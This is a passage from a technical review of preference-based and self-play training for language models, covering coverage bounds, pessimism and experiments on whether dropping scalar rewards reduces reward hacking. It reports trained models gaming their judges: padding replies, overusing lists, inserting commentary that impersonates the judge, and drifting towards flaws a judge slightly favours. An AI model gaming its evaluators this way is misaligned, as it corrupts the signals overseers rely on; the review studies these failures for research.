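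The average-error bound is informative only when R²ε̄ is below one half. At τ = 1, an average error below about 0.07 is enough, but no reply can then become more than 2.7 times as likely, so training has little room to improve the model. At τ = 0.1, the average error must be below about one in a billion, which no practical test set could confirm. At τ = 0.008, R² is about 4 × 10¹⁰⁸. At the anchoring strengths developers use, a good average score on held-out comparisons therefore guarantees almost nothing about the trained policy.

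The bound is smaller if the question is only whether the trained policy beats μ. The rival's ratio is then one, so the error grows by at most a factor of R, which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. A more practical option is to have people compare the trained policy's replies with a chosen rival's. This measures the relevant error directly, but only for that rival.

### Which comparisons do the data need?

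Theorists describe the problem in terms of *coverage*, meaning how well the comparison data include the replies that a policy or its rivals produce. Learning a reward needs less coverage than solving a preference game. Suppose a developer trains pessimistically, scoring each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data, and let π be any policy whose own replies the data cover well.

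- The trained policy's true reward is at least its pessimistic score.
- Its pessimistic score is at least that of π, because training chose the highest.
- The pessimistic score of π is close to its true reward, because the data settle what its replies are worth.

The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any covered policy, even if the data contain no information about other replies. The last step of this argument fails in a preference game, where a policy's value is its win rate against the strongest rival, because that rival may give replies that nobody has compared with anything.

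A game instead requires *unilateral coverage*, which means the data must cover the equilibrium policy's replies against every possible reply, including ones the equilibrium never gives. Qiwen Cui and Simon Du introduced the condition in 2022 for two-player zero-sum games. The name refers to one player departing from the equilibrium while the other stays. If c beat both other replies, for example, the data would need comparisons of c with a and of c with b, but not of a with b.

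The running example shows why the requirement is hard to avoid. Suppose the data contain many comparisons of a with b and of b with c, but none of a with c. A Bradley-Terry model would fill the gap with an assumption and wrongly favour c, but a general preference model has no basis for estimating the share of people who prefer a to c. If that share could be anything from 0 to 100%, the pessimistic policy answers b 45% of the time and c 55%. Its true exploitability is 0.18, worse than the 0.10 of always answering c. In the previous section, where the data narrowed the same share to between 20% and 60%, pessimism reduced exploitability to 0.06.

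Ye and colleagues put numbers on the requirement for the anchored game. Their pessimistic algorithm learns from n recorded comparisons, and its theorem assumes that the true preference function is one of a finite set of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the anchored exploitability is at most

4β √(C/n), where β² = 2 log(number of candidates / δ)

The coverage coefficient C measures how large a candidate preference model's error can be when the equilibrium policy is compared with a rival policy, relative to its error on the recorded data, in the worst case over all rivals. With a million candidate models and 95% confidence, getting the exploitability below 0.1 takes about 54,000 × C comparisons.

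If the data match the equilibrium and its rivals well, C is near one and the number of comparisons needed is manageable. But C can be as large as the growth factor above, even for rivals that obey the anchoring cap, and at τ = 0.1 that would require about 26 trillion comparisons. Ye and colleagues expect C to be extremely large for real language models, because training shifts the probabilities of long replies so much. They conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to learn the optimal policy.

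### When pessimism favours a reply nobody has judged

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that without unilateral coverage, pessimism can push a policy towards the replies with the least data. In its example, the data establish that y₁ always beats y₂ but contain no comparisons involving a third reply, y₃, so any win probability for y₃ is consistent with the data.

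Without anchoring, two cases decide what the pessimistic policy does:

- The rival always gives y₃, and y₃ beats everything else. The policy then wins only when it also gives y₃, and then only half the time. If it gives y₃ with probability p₃, its win rate is p₃/2.
- The rival always gives y₁, and y₁ beats y₃. By the same reasoning, the policy's win rate is p₁/2.

Because p₁ and p₃ add up to at most one, the lower of these two win rates is at most ¼, and it reaches ¼ only if the policy gives y₁ half the time and y₃ the other half. A rival that gives y₂ does no better, since y₁ always beats it. The pessimistic policy therefore gives y₃ half the time, even though nobody has ever judged that reply.

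If people always prefer y₁ to y₃, a policy that always answers y₁ beats the pessimistic policy 75% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The formula printed in the paper would give 100%, but the two policies give the same reply half the time. The figure approaches 100% as the number of unseen replies grows, and a language model has far more possible replies than any dataset can include. With 99 unseen replies instead of one, the pessimistic policy would choose y₁ and each unseen reply 1% of the time, so always answering y₁ would win 99.5% of the time.

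Pessimism about rewards makes the policy avoid replies that have no data, because they get the lowest score that fits the data. Pessimism in a game has the opposite effect. It also applies to the rival's replies, so a rival that gives an unseen reply might win every time, and the policy can protect itself only by giving that reply too.

### Restricting the rival

Gupta and colleagues fix this by restricting the rival to policies that the data cover. In their example, the rival can then give only y₁ or y₂, and the pessimistic policy always answers y₁. More generally, they fix a number C and a set of covered policies. When one reply is drawn from each of any two policies in the set, the squared difference between two plausible preference functions must average at most C times its average on pairs from the *sampling policy*, the one that produced the data. Policies that give each reply at most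 √C times as often as the sampling policy qualify, by the same R² calculation as above.

The resulting guarantee, which is Lemma 3.2 in the paper, is that for every covered rival π',

P*(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ ½ − 2√(C s)

Here π̂ is the restricted pessimistic policy. The spread s is the largest average difference, on pairs from the sampling policy, between any two preference functions that fit the data. The proof requires the true preference function to be among these functions. Because s is inside the square root, halving the loss requires a spread one quarter as large. With C = 9 and s = 0.001, the policy wins at least 31% of comparisons with any covered rival. With s = 0.01, the bound is below zero and gives no guarantee.

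The factor of 2 is unnecessary. It comes from a step that uses the Hellinger distance. The squared difference between two probabilities is never larger than their absolute difference, and using this directly gives ½ − √(C s), which raises the guarantee in the example to about 41%.

The lemma restricts the rival but lets the trained policy give any reply. This is an advantage over the average-error bound, which requires both policies to stay close to μ. However, the lemma guarantees nothing about rivals outside the covered set. If people would have preferred y₃ to y₁, the restricted policy would not reflect that preference, and its exploitability could be as high as 0.5.

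The restriction also depends on how replies are paired in the data. Gupta and colleagues assume that the two replies in a pair come independently from the sampling policy, so if every reply is common in the data, every pair is too. But in the running example without a–c comparisons, every reply is common, so a rule that excluded only rare replies would exclude nothing.

The data can also cover a reply by including similar ones. Gupta and colleagues show that if preferences are linear in some known features of the two replies, the data need to cover the directions in which those features vary, a much weaker requirement than including each reply. A preference model could then correctly predict preferences about an unseen summary because its training data included others of similar length and accuracy. This works only if the features capture what people care about.

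Nobody can list the covered policies of a language model, so the practical algorithm, P3O (Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization), replaces the restriction to those policies with a KL penalty on the rival's distance from the sampling policy. It then maximises an upper bound on the resulting objective. The proof of Lemma 3.2 leaves out the anchoring penalty and assumes an exact solution, so the guarantee does not carry over to the models that P3O trains. In their language model experiments, Gupta and colleagues also set the weight on the sampling policy to zero, because that policy was similar to the reference policy.

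### Collecting the missing comparisons

If a fixed dataset cannot cover every rival, developers can ask people to compare more replies during training, though the choice of replies matters a great deal. Ye and colleagues' online algorithm trains two policies. The main policy is the anchored equilibrium under the judge fitted so far. The second, called the *enhancer*, is trained to produce replies whose comparison with the main policy's replies is most uncertain. People then compare the two policies' replies, and the developer refits the judge.

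The number of rounds depends on the *eluder coefficient*, which limits how often a judge that fits all past comparisons can still be badly wrong about a new pair of policies. If 20 rounds were enough, with a million candidate preference functions and 95% confidence, the theorem would require about 740,000 comparisons per round, or nearly 15 million in total, to reach an anchored exploitability of 0.1. However, this number does not grow exponentially as τ shrinks. The theorem guarantees only that the policy from at least one round is good enough, so the developer has to find it with a validation set.

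The theorem also assumes that we can find exactly both the equilibrium and the rival policy the judge is most uncertain about, which nobody can do for a large network. In practice, Ye and colleagues approximate the equilibrium with self-play IPO. To approximate the rival, called the enhancer, they sample several replies from the main policy and keep the winner of a small tournament. This selects strong replies, which may not be the ones the judge is least sure about.

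Nan and colleagues avoid computing equilibria or fitting a separate preference model. In the game they built for INPO, described earlier, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with 1/τ, so the difficulty depends sharply on the anchor. Their bound implies that, with 95% probability, success takes more than about 3,400 samples at τ = 0.02 and more than 470 billion at τ = 0.008.

Their own method, ENPO (Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization), compares replies from earlier versions of the policy with replies from an explorer, a policy trained to expose poorly covered parts of the game. It then estimates how each reply would do against the current policy and fits the next policy to those estimates. An extra term rewards the new policy for staying likely to produce its recent replies, which keeps exploration from destabilising training. They prove that ENPO removes the exponential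 dependence on 1/τ. A variant that needs additional idealised computations achieves total regret (the sum of the successive policies' anchored gaps) of order log T over T rounds, so the average gap falls almost as fast as 1/T.

These results assume a finite set of policies that contains the reference policy, the equilibrium and, for any policy not already close to equilibrium, its exact next update. A real network may be unable to represent that update. The proofs also assume that people's preferences are antisymmetric.

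Lee and colleagues study the simplest strategy, *greedy sampling*, which plays the equilibrium under the current estimate and learns from the resulting comparisons. Their judge compares replies through d known features and a skew-symmetric matrix, as in the General Preference Model. They also assume that the available replies cover the features well enough for the data to include every direction needed to estimate the judge, which makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. Greedy sampling then has a total regret of about d⁴(log T)²/τ, or d²√T if that is smaller, leaving out other constants.

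The dependence on d makes the bound less informative for large models. With 1,000 features, d²√T falls below T only after about a trillion comparisons. A second strategy first explores, then commits to one policy. Its regret grows as √(rT/τ), where the rank of the matrix is at most 2r. This bound is better for large d when the available replies cover the features evenly. The strategy suits preferences whose many features combine in only a few ways.

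### Penalising uneven win rates

A policy can win often on average and still lose badly in some cases. To account for this, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) changes the payoff from a reply's average win probability to a *convex risk measure*, a tool from finance that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One example is the average over only the worst 10% of cases. A reply that beats most opponents but loses badly to a few then scores lower than one that does moderately well against all of them.

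Self-play still works after this change, even though the two players' adjusted payoffs no longer add up to a constant. Horwitz and colleagues prove that both players still face the same optimization problem. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure, so one player's adjusted payoff for each reply is the other's plus one. The game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, so a developer needs to train only one model.

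Their proof of fast convergence requires the anchoring strength τ to exceed twice a constant that depends on the risk measure, so it covers a weakly anchored model only if the aversion to risk is slight. Under this condition, they show that the error from learning on a fixed dataset of n comparisons shrinks at a rate of about 1/n, the same as without the risk adjustment, though with larger constants.

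A developer can also apply a risk measure across groups of annotators, which changes the equilibrium, or across prompts, which changes how training proceeds but not the equilibrium for each prompt. In every case, the calculation uses the learned preference, so it penalises only the variation that the learned preference captures. In the running example, each reply has one fixed win probability against a rival that always answers c. There is therefore no variation to penalise, and always answering c is still an equilibrium under the faulty judge.

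## Do preference-trained models hack less in experiments?

Experiments have not shown that language models hack less when training drops the scalar reward. In the most direct comparison, a model trained by Nash learning padded its replies about as much as a model trained on a reward. Researchers who do report less hacking changed several things at once.

In their review of earlier work, Munos and colleagues write that optimising preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", but they did not test this. Their tournament measured win rates, and they suspected one model trained on preferences against a fixed opponent of exploiting its judge.

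### Longer replies and more lists

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct comparison while testing P3O, their pessimistic method. For each of two tasks, they fitted a pairwise preference model and a Bradley-Terry reward model to the same human comparisons. The first task was summarising Reddit posts, with a T5 policy of 770 million parameters and preference and reward models of 3 billion. The second was writing an assistant's next turn in a conversation, with PaLM-based models of 8 billion parameters for all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash then chose between the trained policies' outputs.

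Four of their methods form a grid:

| | Bradley-Terry reward | Pairwise preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Without pessimism | REINFORCE | Nash-EMA |
| With pessimism | PRPO | P3O |

REINFORCE is a basic policy gradient method that here maximises the reward model's score. PRPO is P3O with its preference function restricted to the Bradley-Terry form. Gupta and colleagues also trained a model with DPO.

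On the assistant task, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote replies about 40 to 50% longer than those of PRPO and P3O. REINFORCE formatted nearly every reply as a list, and Nash-EMA did so more than half the time. DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA all showed clear signs of padding their summaries, while PRPO and P3O settled at the average length of the summaries people had preferred. The pairwise judge may have made lists somewhat less common, but pessimism controlled length with either kind of judge.

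The table shows how often Gemini preferred Nash-EMA's reply to each rival's, using the best checkpoint of every method:

| Rival | Summaries | Assistant replies | Assistant replies, with Gemini told to value concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53% | 80% | 51% |
| REINFORCE | 51% | 71% | 55% |
| PRPO | 42% | 76% | 42% |
| P3O | 34% | 67% | 41% |

Nash-EMA beat every other method on the assistant task when Gemini judged the replies, but it lost its lead when Gupta and colleagues told Gemini to prefer replies that were both helpful and concise. They explain that Gemini, like the judge used in training, had favored long replies full of lists, so its first judgments could not reveal the padding. The new prompt is not ground truth either, since it only replaces one standard with another, and the study did not ask people which replies they preferred.

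The best support for the original claim is Nash-EMA's lead over REINFORCE, which shrank but did not disappear under the concise prompt. The two methods were level on summaries, at 51% for the best checkpoints and 50% at the end of training. REINFORCE also has no opponent, so the judge is not the only difference between the methods.

PRPO and P3O are a closer match because they share an algorithm. Gemini rated P3O's replies above PRPO's 53% of the time on summaries and 59% on the assistant task, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that general preference models have an advantage. With the concise prompt, it rated P3O's replies higher 51% of the time. Both methods kept reply length under control, so this advantage may have little to do with hacking.

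With weak anchoring, REINFORCE's win rate against the reference model stayed close to 100% by the training judge's estimate, even as Gemini's evaluations of its summaries got worse and worse.

KL divergence was no better as a warning sign of hacking, though Gupta and colleagues contradict themselves on this point. They write in the main text that, on summarization, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference model than P3O and PRPO but still inflated the length of its summaries. In the caption to the same plot, they write that the pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, had the lower KL divergence. The main text is more plausible because P3O and PRPO used τ = 10⁻⁵. At that setting, a KL divergence of 60 is penalized only as much as a 0.0006 drop in win rate, so the penalty hardly kept them close to the reference model.

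A simple example shows how a policy can pad its replies with little divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model stops after each sentence with probability 1/3, so its replies average three sentences. A policy that stops with probability 2/9 averages 4.5 sentences, 50% more, and its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.13.

Gupta and colleagues tested the central idea in their theory, the restriction on the rival, only in a small simulation with three replies. In one version, the true preferences form a cycle in which y₁ beats y₂ 55% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 72.5% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 72.5% of the time. They sampled y₃ rarely, collected 500 comparisons and searched for the best policy by brute force. The restricted method did well throughout, especially when y₃ was both rare and unpopular. When y₃ was a good reply, training without pessimism could also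 do well, because a few comparisons were enough to show that y₃ was good.

### A judge that compares two answers

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a judge that compares answers can be easier to fool than one that assesses them one at a time. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model acts as the judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics questions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read one solution, and the reward was the share of eight votes that accepted its final answer.

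Training never used the correct answers, but Kenton and colleagues used them to check the judge. They define reward hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth during training. The baseline policy soon hacked the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this.

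They then showed the judge two solutions from the policy and gave the one it preferred a reward of 1 and the other 0. This is self-play preference optimization with a group of two. They hoped that a correct solution would help the judge recognize an incorrect one, but the policy hacked the pairwise judge faster than the baseline. They explain that the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

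When a judge compares two solutions that are both right or both wrong, it must still choose a winner, but correctness gives it no reason to prefer either. Training then rewards whatever decides the choice, such as confidence or layout. If the policy is right 70% of the time and its two solutions are independent, both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%, so this happens in 58% of pairs. The real share is probably higher, because two solutions to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

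Kenton and colleagues describe the pairwise test as preliminary. They trained on the full dataset without holding out any questions, used seven votes instead of eight, and did not study the solutions in detail. The baseline used the same data. Mathematics questions have right answers, so there are no real preference cycles for a pairwise judge to capture. The result weakens the idea that comparing is inherently harder to hack, but it doesn't settle what happens on questions of taste.

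Their main result concerns debate, a different two-player game. The policy writes a solution as the solver, the same model then argues against it as the critic, and the judge reads both. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than in the baseline, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy on held-out questions was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The comparison pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the comparison because they treat several attempts at one question as independent.

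Debate worked only with a length limit on critiques, which was at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge liked. A zero-sum game therefore doesn't prevent hacking by itself. The critic can help the judge by pointing out a mistake, whereas an opponent in the preference game only offers a rival answer.

### Preferences in several dimensions

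The largest reported gains for a cyclic preference model come from Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a scalar reward folds many qualities, such as accuracy and style, into one number, and that training then exaggerates whichever quality the number is most sensitive to. Their method, GPRL, keeps those qualities apart for longer. It uses the General Preference Model as its judge and works in four steps:

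1. The policy writes eight replies to a prompt, and the preference model gives each a vector of six numbers, which GPRL treats as three pairs.
2. Each pair of numbers produces its own comparison score between two replies. GPRL averages a reply's score against the other seven, separately for each pair.
3. It rescales the three averages so that each has the same spread within the group, then adds them with weights that depend on the prompt.
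4. The total determines how much more or less likely training makes the reply.

The rescaling stops one dimension from dominating just because its numbers are large. The policy still receives one number per reply, as in other self-play methods.

Umer and colleagues look for hacking by checking whether the differences between replies become concentrated in one of the judge's three scoring dimensions. They track each dimension's share of the total variance. If the shares move too far from their starting values, a controller lowers the weight of the dimension that has grown and tightens the anchor. This needs no new human labels, but it can only detect changes in the judge's own dimensions. If the judge wrongly rewards invented references equally on all three, the shares stay the same. Progress can also be flagged as hacking. When the threshold for intervening was very low, the results were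 worse than with no controller.

The trained models started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, and were tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's replies against its own. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the evaluator's preference for long replies. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a standard method that scores each reply relative to the others in its group.

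| Training method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward | 41.92% |
| GPRL with one pair of dimensions | 44.21% |
| GPRL with three pairs | 56.51% |

GPRL's replies were also shorter, averaging 1,600 against 1,893. The paper gives these lengths in tokens, but they are probably in characters, since replies in training stopped at 512 tokens. The controller accounted for 3.67 points of the win rate after three passes through the training data and 8.65 points after five. Pooling the three dimensions before rescaling lowered the win rate by about 4 points and raised the average length to 2,104.

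Umer and colleagues say that GPRL with one pair of dimensions is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry-style scalar reward, and they credit the rest of the gain to the extra dimensions. But one pair can already represent cyclic preferences, for example with three vectors 120 degrees apart. Going from one pair to three therefore tests the effect of a more detailed preference model, not the effect of allowing cycles.

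GPRL also comes with a proof that it rejects an exploiting policy, which improves on one dimension and gets worse on the others. The proof assumes that the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain, so the exploiting policy has the lower total by assumption. It then compares GPRL with a scalar reward that is assumed to prefer the exploiting policy. A scalar reward that weighted the dimensions properly would reject that policy too.

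Their results also include a comparison that favours the scalar side. They report results for two older self-play methods, SPPO and General Preference Optimization (GPO), with both kinds of judge at two sizes. In each cell below, the Bradley-Terry judge comes first and the General Preference Model second:

| Method and judge size | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
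|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 40.01%, 36.06% | 42.12%, 45.61% | 2,136, 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 42.55%, 39.45% | 40.92%, 41.64% | 1,948, 2,385 |
| GPO, 2 billion | 42.21%, 37.74% | 44.20%, 48.25% | 2,151, 2,582 |
| GPO, 8 billion | 40.37%, 38.98% | 38.56%, 41.54% | 1,969, 3,249 |

In all four rows, the more flexible judge led to longer replies and a higher ordinary win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate, which looks like length hacking. So GPRL's gains probably come from its rescaling and controller at least as much as from the preference model. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one starting model and one preference dataset, and that GPRL inherits any bias in its judge.

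### Pairwise judges for images

Image generators also hack their reward models, with visible damage. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train image generators on scalar reward models. The images became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another, while the scores kept rising. They then had a pairwise model compare every pair of images in a group and used each image's win rate as its reward. They report that this substantially reduced the hacking and improved results by 5.84% on their own benchmark.

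They attribute the original problem to the way GRPO rescales scores, which is to subtract the group's average and divide by the standard deviation. If the images are nearly alike, the standard deviation is tiny, so a trivial difference in score becomes a strong training signal.

This explanation is incomplete, because Pref-GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. Suppose four images score 1.000, 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003. Their rescaled rewards are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a pairwise judge puts the images in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which rescale to the same four numbers. The benefit more likely comes from a judge that orders similar images more reliably, or from ignoring the size of an unusually high score. Neither requires cyclic preferences, and developers could also rank images by their scalar scores.

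Some evidence suggests that pairwise judges are more reliable. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a system for generating driving scenes, a pairwise model predicted the preferred image of a vehicle on 95% of test pairs, while a Bradley-Terry model using the same frozen image network was correct on 91%. But accuracy on held-out pairs guarantees little about how a trained policy will behave.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* reports that self-play on a general preference function beat earlier preference methods for training Stable Diffusion models. But it credits the pull towards the reference model with limiting reward hacking, and scalar-reward methods can use that too. *Think Before You Score* (2026) trains image generators on scalar rewards, mainly because comparing every pair takes too much computation. It also notes that comparing only some of the pairs makes an image's reward depend on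 which other images it was compared with.

### Less hacking with a scalar reward

Developers can also reduce hacking without giving up the scalar reward, as PRPO did. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on Bradley-Terry rewards for counselling and for creative writing. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

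To reduce hacking, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read samples of the replies during training, describe suspicious habits that the reward seemed to encourage, and write a penalty for each. A second model checked every new reply against the list, and each match lowered the reward. Final scores rose to 3.80 and 60.5, and peak scores rose too. Retraining the reward model on these habits did not prevent hacking. The study did not test a pairwise judge, so it cannot compare the two kinds of signal, but it shows how much a scalar method can gain when a model keeps looking for exploits during training.

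*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system that trains chat models on scalar scores and then measures win rates with both a scalar and a pairwise model, partly to limit reward hacking. A policy that has learned to exploit quirks of the scalar model gains less if the pairwise model doesn't share them.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) lists mixed results on whether a scalar reward model should learn from pairs or from individual scores. Learning from pairs helped in mathematical reasoning and in rating speech quality, but neither method was consistently better in Atari games. The finished model gives one score per reply in either case, so these results don't test the scalar assumption.

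### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have kept the data and the judge the same while changing only the scalar assumption. PRPO and P3O come close, as do the four pairs of judges in the SPPO and GPO results. But each comparison uses two separately fitted networks, whose errors can differ on any pair of replies, whether or not the preferences are cyclic. P3O's judge also has the advantage of reading both replies together.

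A cleaner test would train two policies from the verdicts of one pairwise judge, one directly on the verdicts and the other on Bradley-Terry scores fitted to them, with the same algorithm and anchoring strength. People would then compare the two policies' outputs with each other and with the reference model's.

In the running example, with no anchoring and the replies sampled equally, training on the fitted scores leads to a policy that always answers c if the judge matches people's preferences, while training on the verdicts leads to the von Neumann winner. With the faulty judge, both methods lead to a policy that always answers c. Dropping the scalar assumption should therefore help when the judge has learned a real cycle, but it cannot correct a judge that is wrong about which reply people prefer.

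The experimenters would also need a way to count the judge's errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* proposes excluding near-ties and counting the comparisons in which the average verdict of several preference models contradicts the true preference. With a margin of 0.05, the faulty judge's verdict on a and c would count as an error, because only 40% of people prefer c. In small experiments, policies trained to seek disagreement among the models produced more such errors on new prompts than the reference policies did. Those experiments used a synthetic oracle instead of people, but a test for real cycles would need repeated human labels.

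## Does self-play drift towards the judge's mistakes?

Self-play does drift towards a judge's mistakes, and even a slight bias can come to dominate the policy if training runs long enough. The drift comes from using a biased judgement repeatedly, which training against a fixed opponent also does.

### A flaw with a slight advantage

Suppose replies are either clean or flawed, where the flaw might be an invented reference or a stock opening phrase. The judge rates two replies of the same kind as equal, but prefers a flawed reply to a clean one with probability ½ + δ. If a share q of the policy's replies are flawed, then against a reply sampled from the policy, a flawed reply wins with probability ½ + (1 − q)δ and a clean reply wins with probability ½ − qδ. The gap is δ for any q.

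The self-play update, with step size η, multiplies each reply's probability by exp(η × its win rate), so each step adds ηδ to the log odds of a flawed reply. With η = 1 and δ = 0.05, which means that the judge picks the flawed reply 55% of the time, a flaw in 1% of replies spreads to 99% in about 184 steps:

| Steps | Flawed replies | Win rate of a flawed reply | Win rate of a clean reply | Random pairs with one of each |
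|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 54.95% | 49.95% | 2% |
| 48 | 10% | 54.5% | 49.5% | 18% |
| 92 | 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 136 | 90% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 18% |
| 184 | 99% | 50.05% | 45.05% | 2% |

As the opponent acquires the flaw too, a flawed reply no longer wins more than half the time. But a reply without the flaw then loses more often, so training doesn't push the policy back towards replies without it.

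The last column shows why developers can easily miss the bias. If people are indifferent, developers need about 400 human votes on mixed pairs to distinguish an even split from 55–45. At the start, they would have to sample about 20,000 random pairs to find that many mixed ones.

In this model, self-play is no worse than training against a fixed opponent. The gap in win rates is δ against any opponent, so a policy that took the same steps against the reference model would acquire the flaw just as fast.

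The opponent matters once there is a third kind of reply. Suppose clean and flawed replies both beat plainly bad ones 95% of the time. If 80% of the opponent's replies are bad, the win rates of clean and flawed replies differ by only 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. With a fixed opponent, the gap stays at 0.01. In self-play, the bad replies disappear as the policy improves, so the gap grows to 0.05 and the drift becomes five times as fast.

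*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for IPO. If preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with a few good replies and a long tail of bad ones, sampling more from the top of the ranking widens the gaps between the good replies in the trained policy.

In the tournament that Munos and colleagues ran, the fixed-opponent model did worst, which is evidence against self-play drifting towards the judge's mistakes. This may be because a policy that already beats a weak opponent almost every time gains little from real improvements, so the judge's quirks may determine what training rewards.

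### Fixed and moving anchors

With a fixed anchor, the drift stops when the log odds of the flaw equal their value under the reference policy μ plus δ/τ. With δ = 0.05, a flaw in 1% of the reference model's replies ends up in 1.6% of the trained model's replies for τ = 0.1, 11% for τ = 0.02 and 60% for τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose, it ends up in 84%.

Wang and colleagues move the anchor in Magnetic Preference Optimization, which removes this limit. With τ = 0.1, each round adds another 0.5 to the log odds, and the flaw's probability passes 99% in the nineteenth round.

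Chen and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of IPO on a fixed set of preferences. In each round, the reference policy is a geometric mixture of the current policy, with weight α, and a fixed policy, with weight 1 − α. A share λ of the sampled replies comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. They assume that a single ranking of replies explains the preferences, and that preferences are stronger between replies ranked further apart.

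With α = 1, the policy eventually always gives the top-ranked reply. With α below 1, it still concentrates on that reply as η/(1 − α) grows. When the judge is right, always giving that reply is also optimal in the unanchored game, and the only loss is variety. But the policy may concentrate on a flawed reply if the judge is wrong.

They also argue that a more diverse reference policy cannot fundamentally prevent the concentration, because its influence fades with each round. In the two-kind model, its influence fades only when α = 1. Otherwise the log odds settle at μ's value plus ηδ/(1 − α), so the reference policy keeps its full influence. With η = 1 and α = 0.99, a flaw found in 1% of the reference model's replies ends up in 60% of the trained model's, but a flaw found in one reply in 10,000 ends up in only 1.5%. The paper's bound on the final concentration leaves out the reference policy,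 so it can hold only when η/(1 − α) is large enough to outweigh μ's preferences.

Cyclic preferences cause a different problem. Suppose three replies form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability ½ + m. Chen and colleagues show that the policy circles the even mixture without settling on it if

α² + m²η²λ²/3 > 1

Sampling more replies from a fixed source lowers λ, which can make training stable by stopping the circling when α is below 1. But it doesn't make training less biased in the two-kind model, where λ has no effect on the flaw because the gap in win rates is the same against every opponent.

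They also simulated 3,000 rounds on small preference matrices built from human ratings of four replies to each prompt. Larger values of α or ηλ produced stronger oscillation in the 118 cyclic matrices and drove the policy towards a single reply in the 4,924 consistently ranked ones. These simulations update tables of probabilities, so we can learn little from them about how fast a language model would drift. They also don't show how common cycles are, because the researchers compared each pair of replies on one randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness, and this method can itself create cycles.

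### Reply length with a fixed judge

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, approximate the same self-play update in SPPO. Their judge was PairRM, a pairwise preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, which stayed fixed throughout. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds, sampling new replies from the current policy each time, and ran DPO and IPO in the same way for comparison. The table gives the average reply length in characters and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after each round:

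| Method | Length after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1,855, 2,019, 2,163 | 24.8%, 26.9%, 28.5% |
| DPO | 1,723, 2,028, 2,189 | 23.8%, 24.2%, 22.3% |
| IPO | 1,693, 2,660, 2,760 | 23.8%, 21.1%, 20.1% |

The starting model's replies averaged 1,676 characters, and its win rate was 17.1%. Replies grew longer with every method, but only SPPO improved in every round. PairRM ranked the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, but GPT-4 Turbo rated SPPO much higher. Wu and colleagues attribute this to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias towards long replies. All three methods trained on the current policy's replies and used the same judge, so the choice of opponent doesn't explain why IPO drifted so much further.

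They also argue that SPPO had not overoptimised PairRM, because using it to pick the best of 16 replies still raised the final model's win rate to 32.1%. That is reasonable evidence that PairRM was still useful after three rounds. But some of the added length seems to have brought little benefit. When they estimated each win rate during training from two replies instead of five, the final model's replies averaged 1,961 characters and its length-controlled win rate was almost the same, at 28.3%.

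Three rounds can involve a lot of optimisation. The step size was 1,000, so an exact update would add 50 to the log odds of a flaw with δ = 0.05 in a single round. A network trained for one pass over 20,000 prompts presumably achieves only a small part of that increase.

### A judge retrained on the policy's replies

Developers can try to remove the bias by collecting new human comparisons and refitting the judge. If they compare only the current policy's replies with one another, it helps to do this early. The faulty judge in the running example is wrong only about a and c. When the policy gives each reply a third of the time, 22% of random pairs compare a with c. When it answers c 89% of the time and a 5%, only 9% do, and once it always answers c, none do. Refitting at that point would miss the fact that 60% of people prefer a to c, which earlier comparisons would have revealed.

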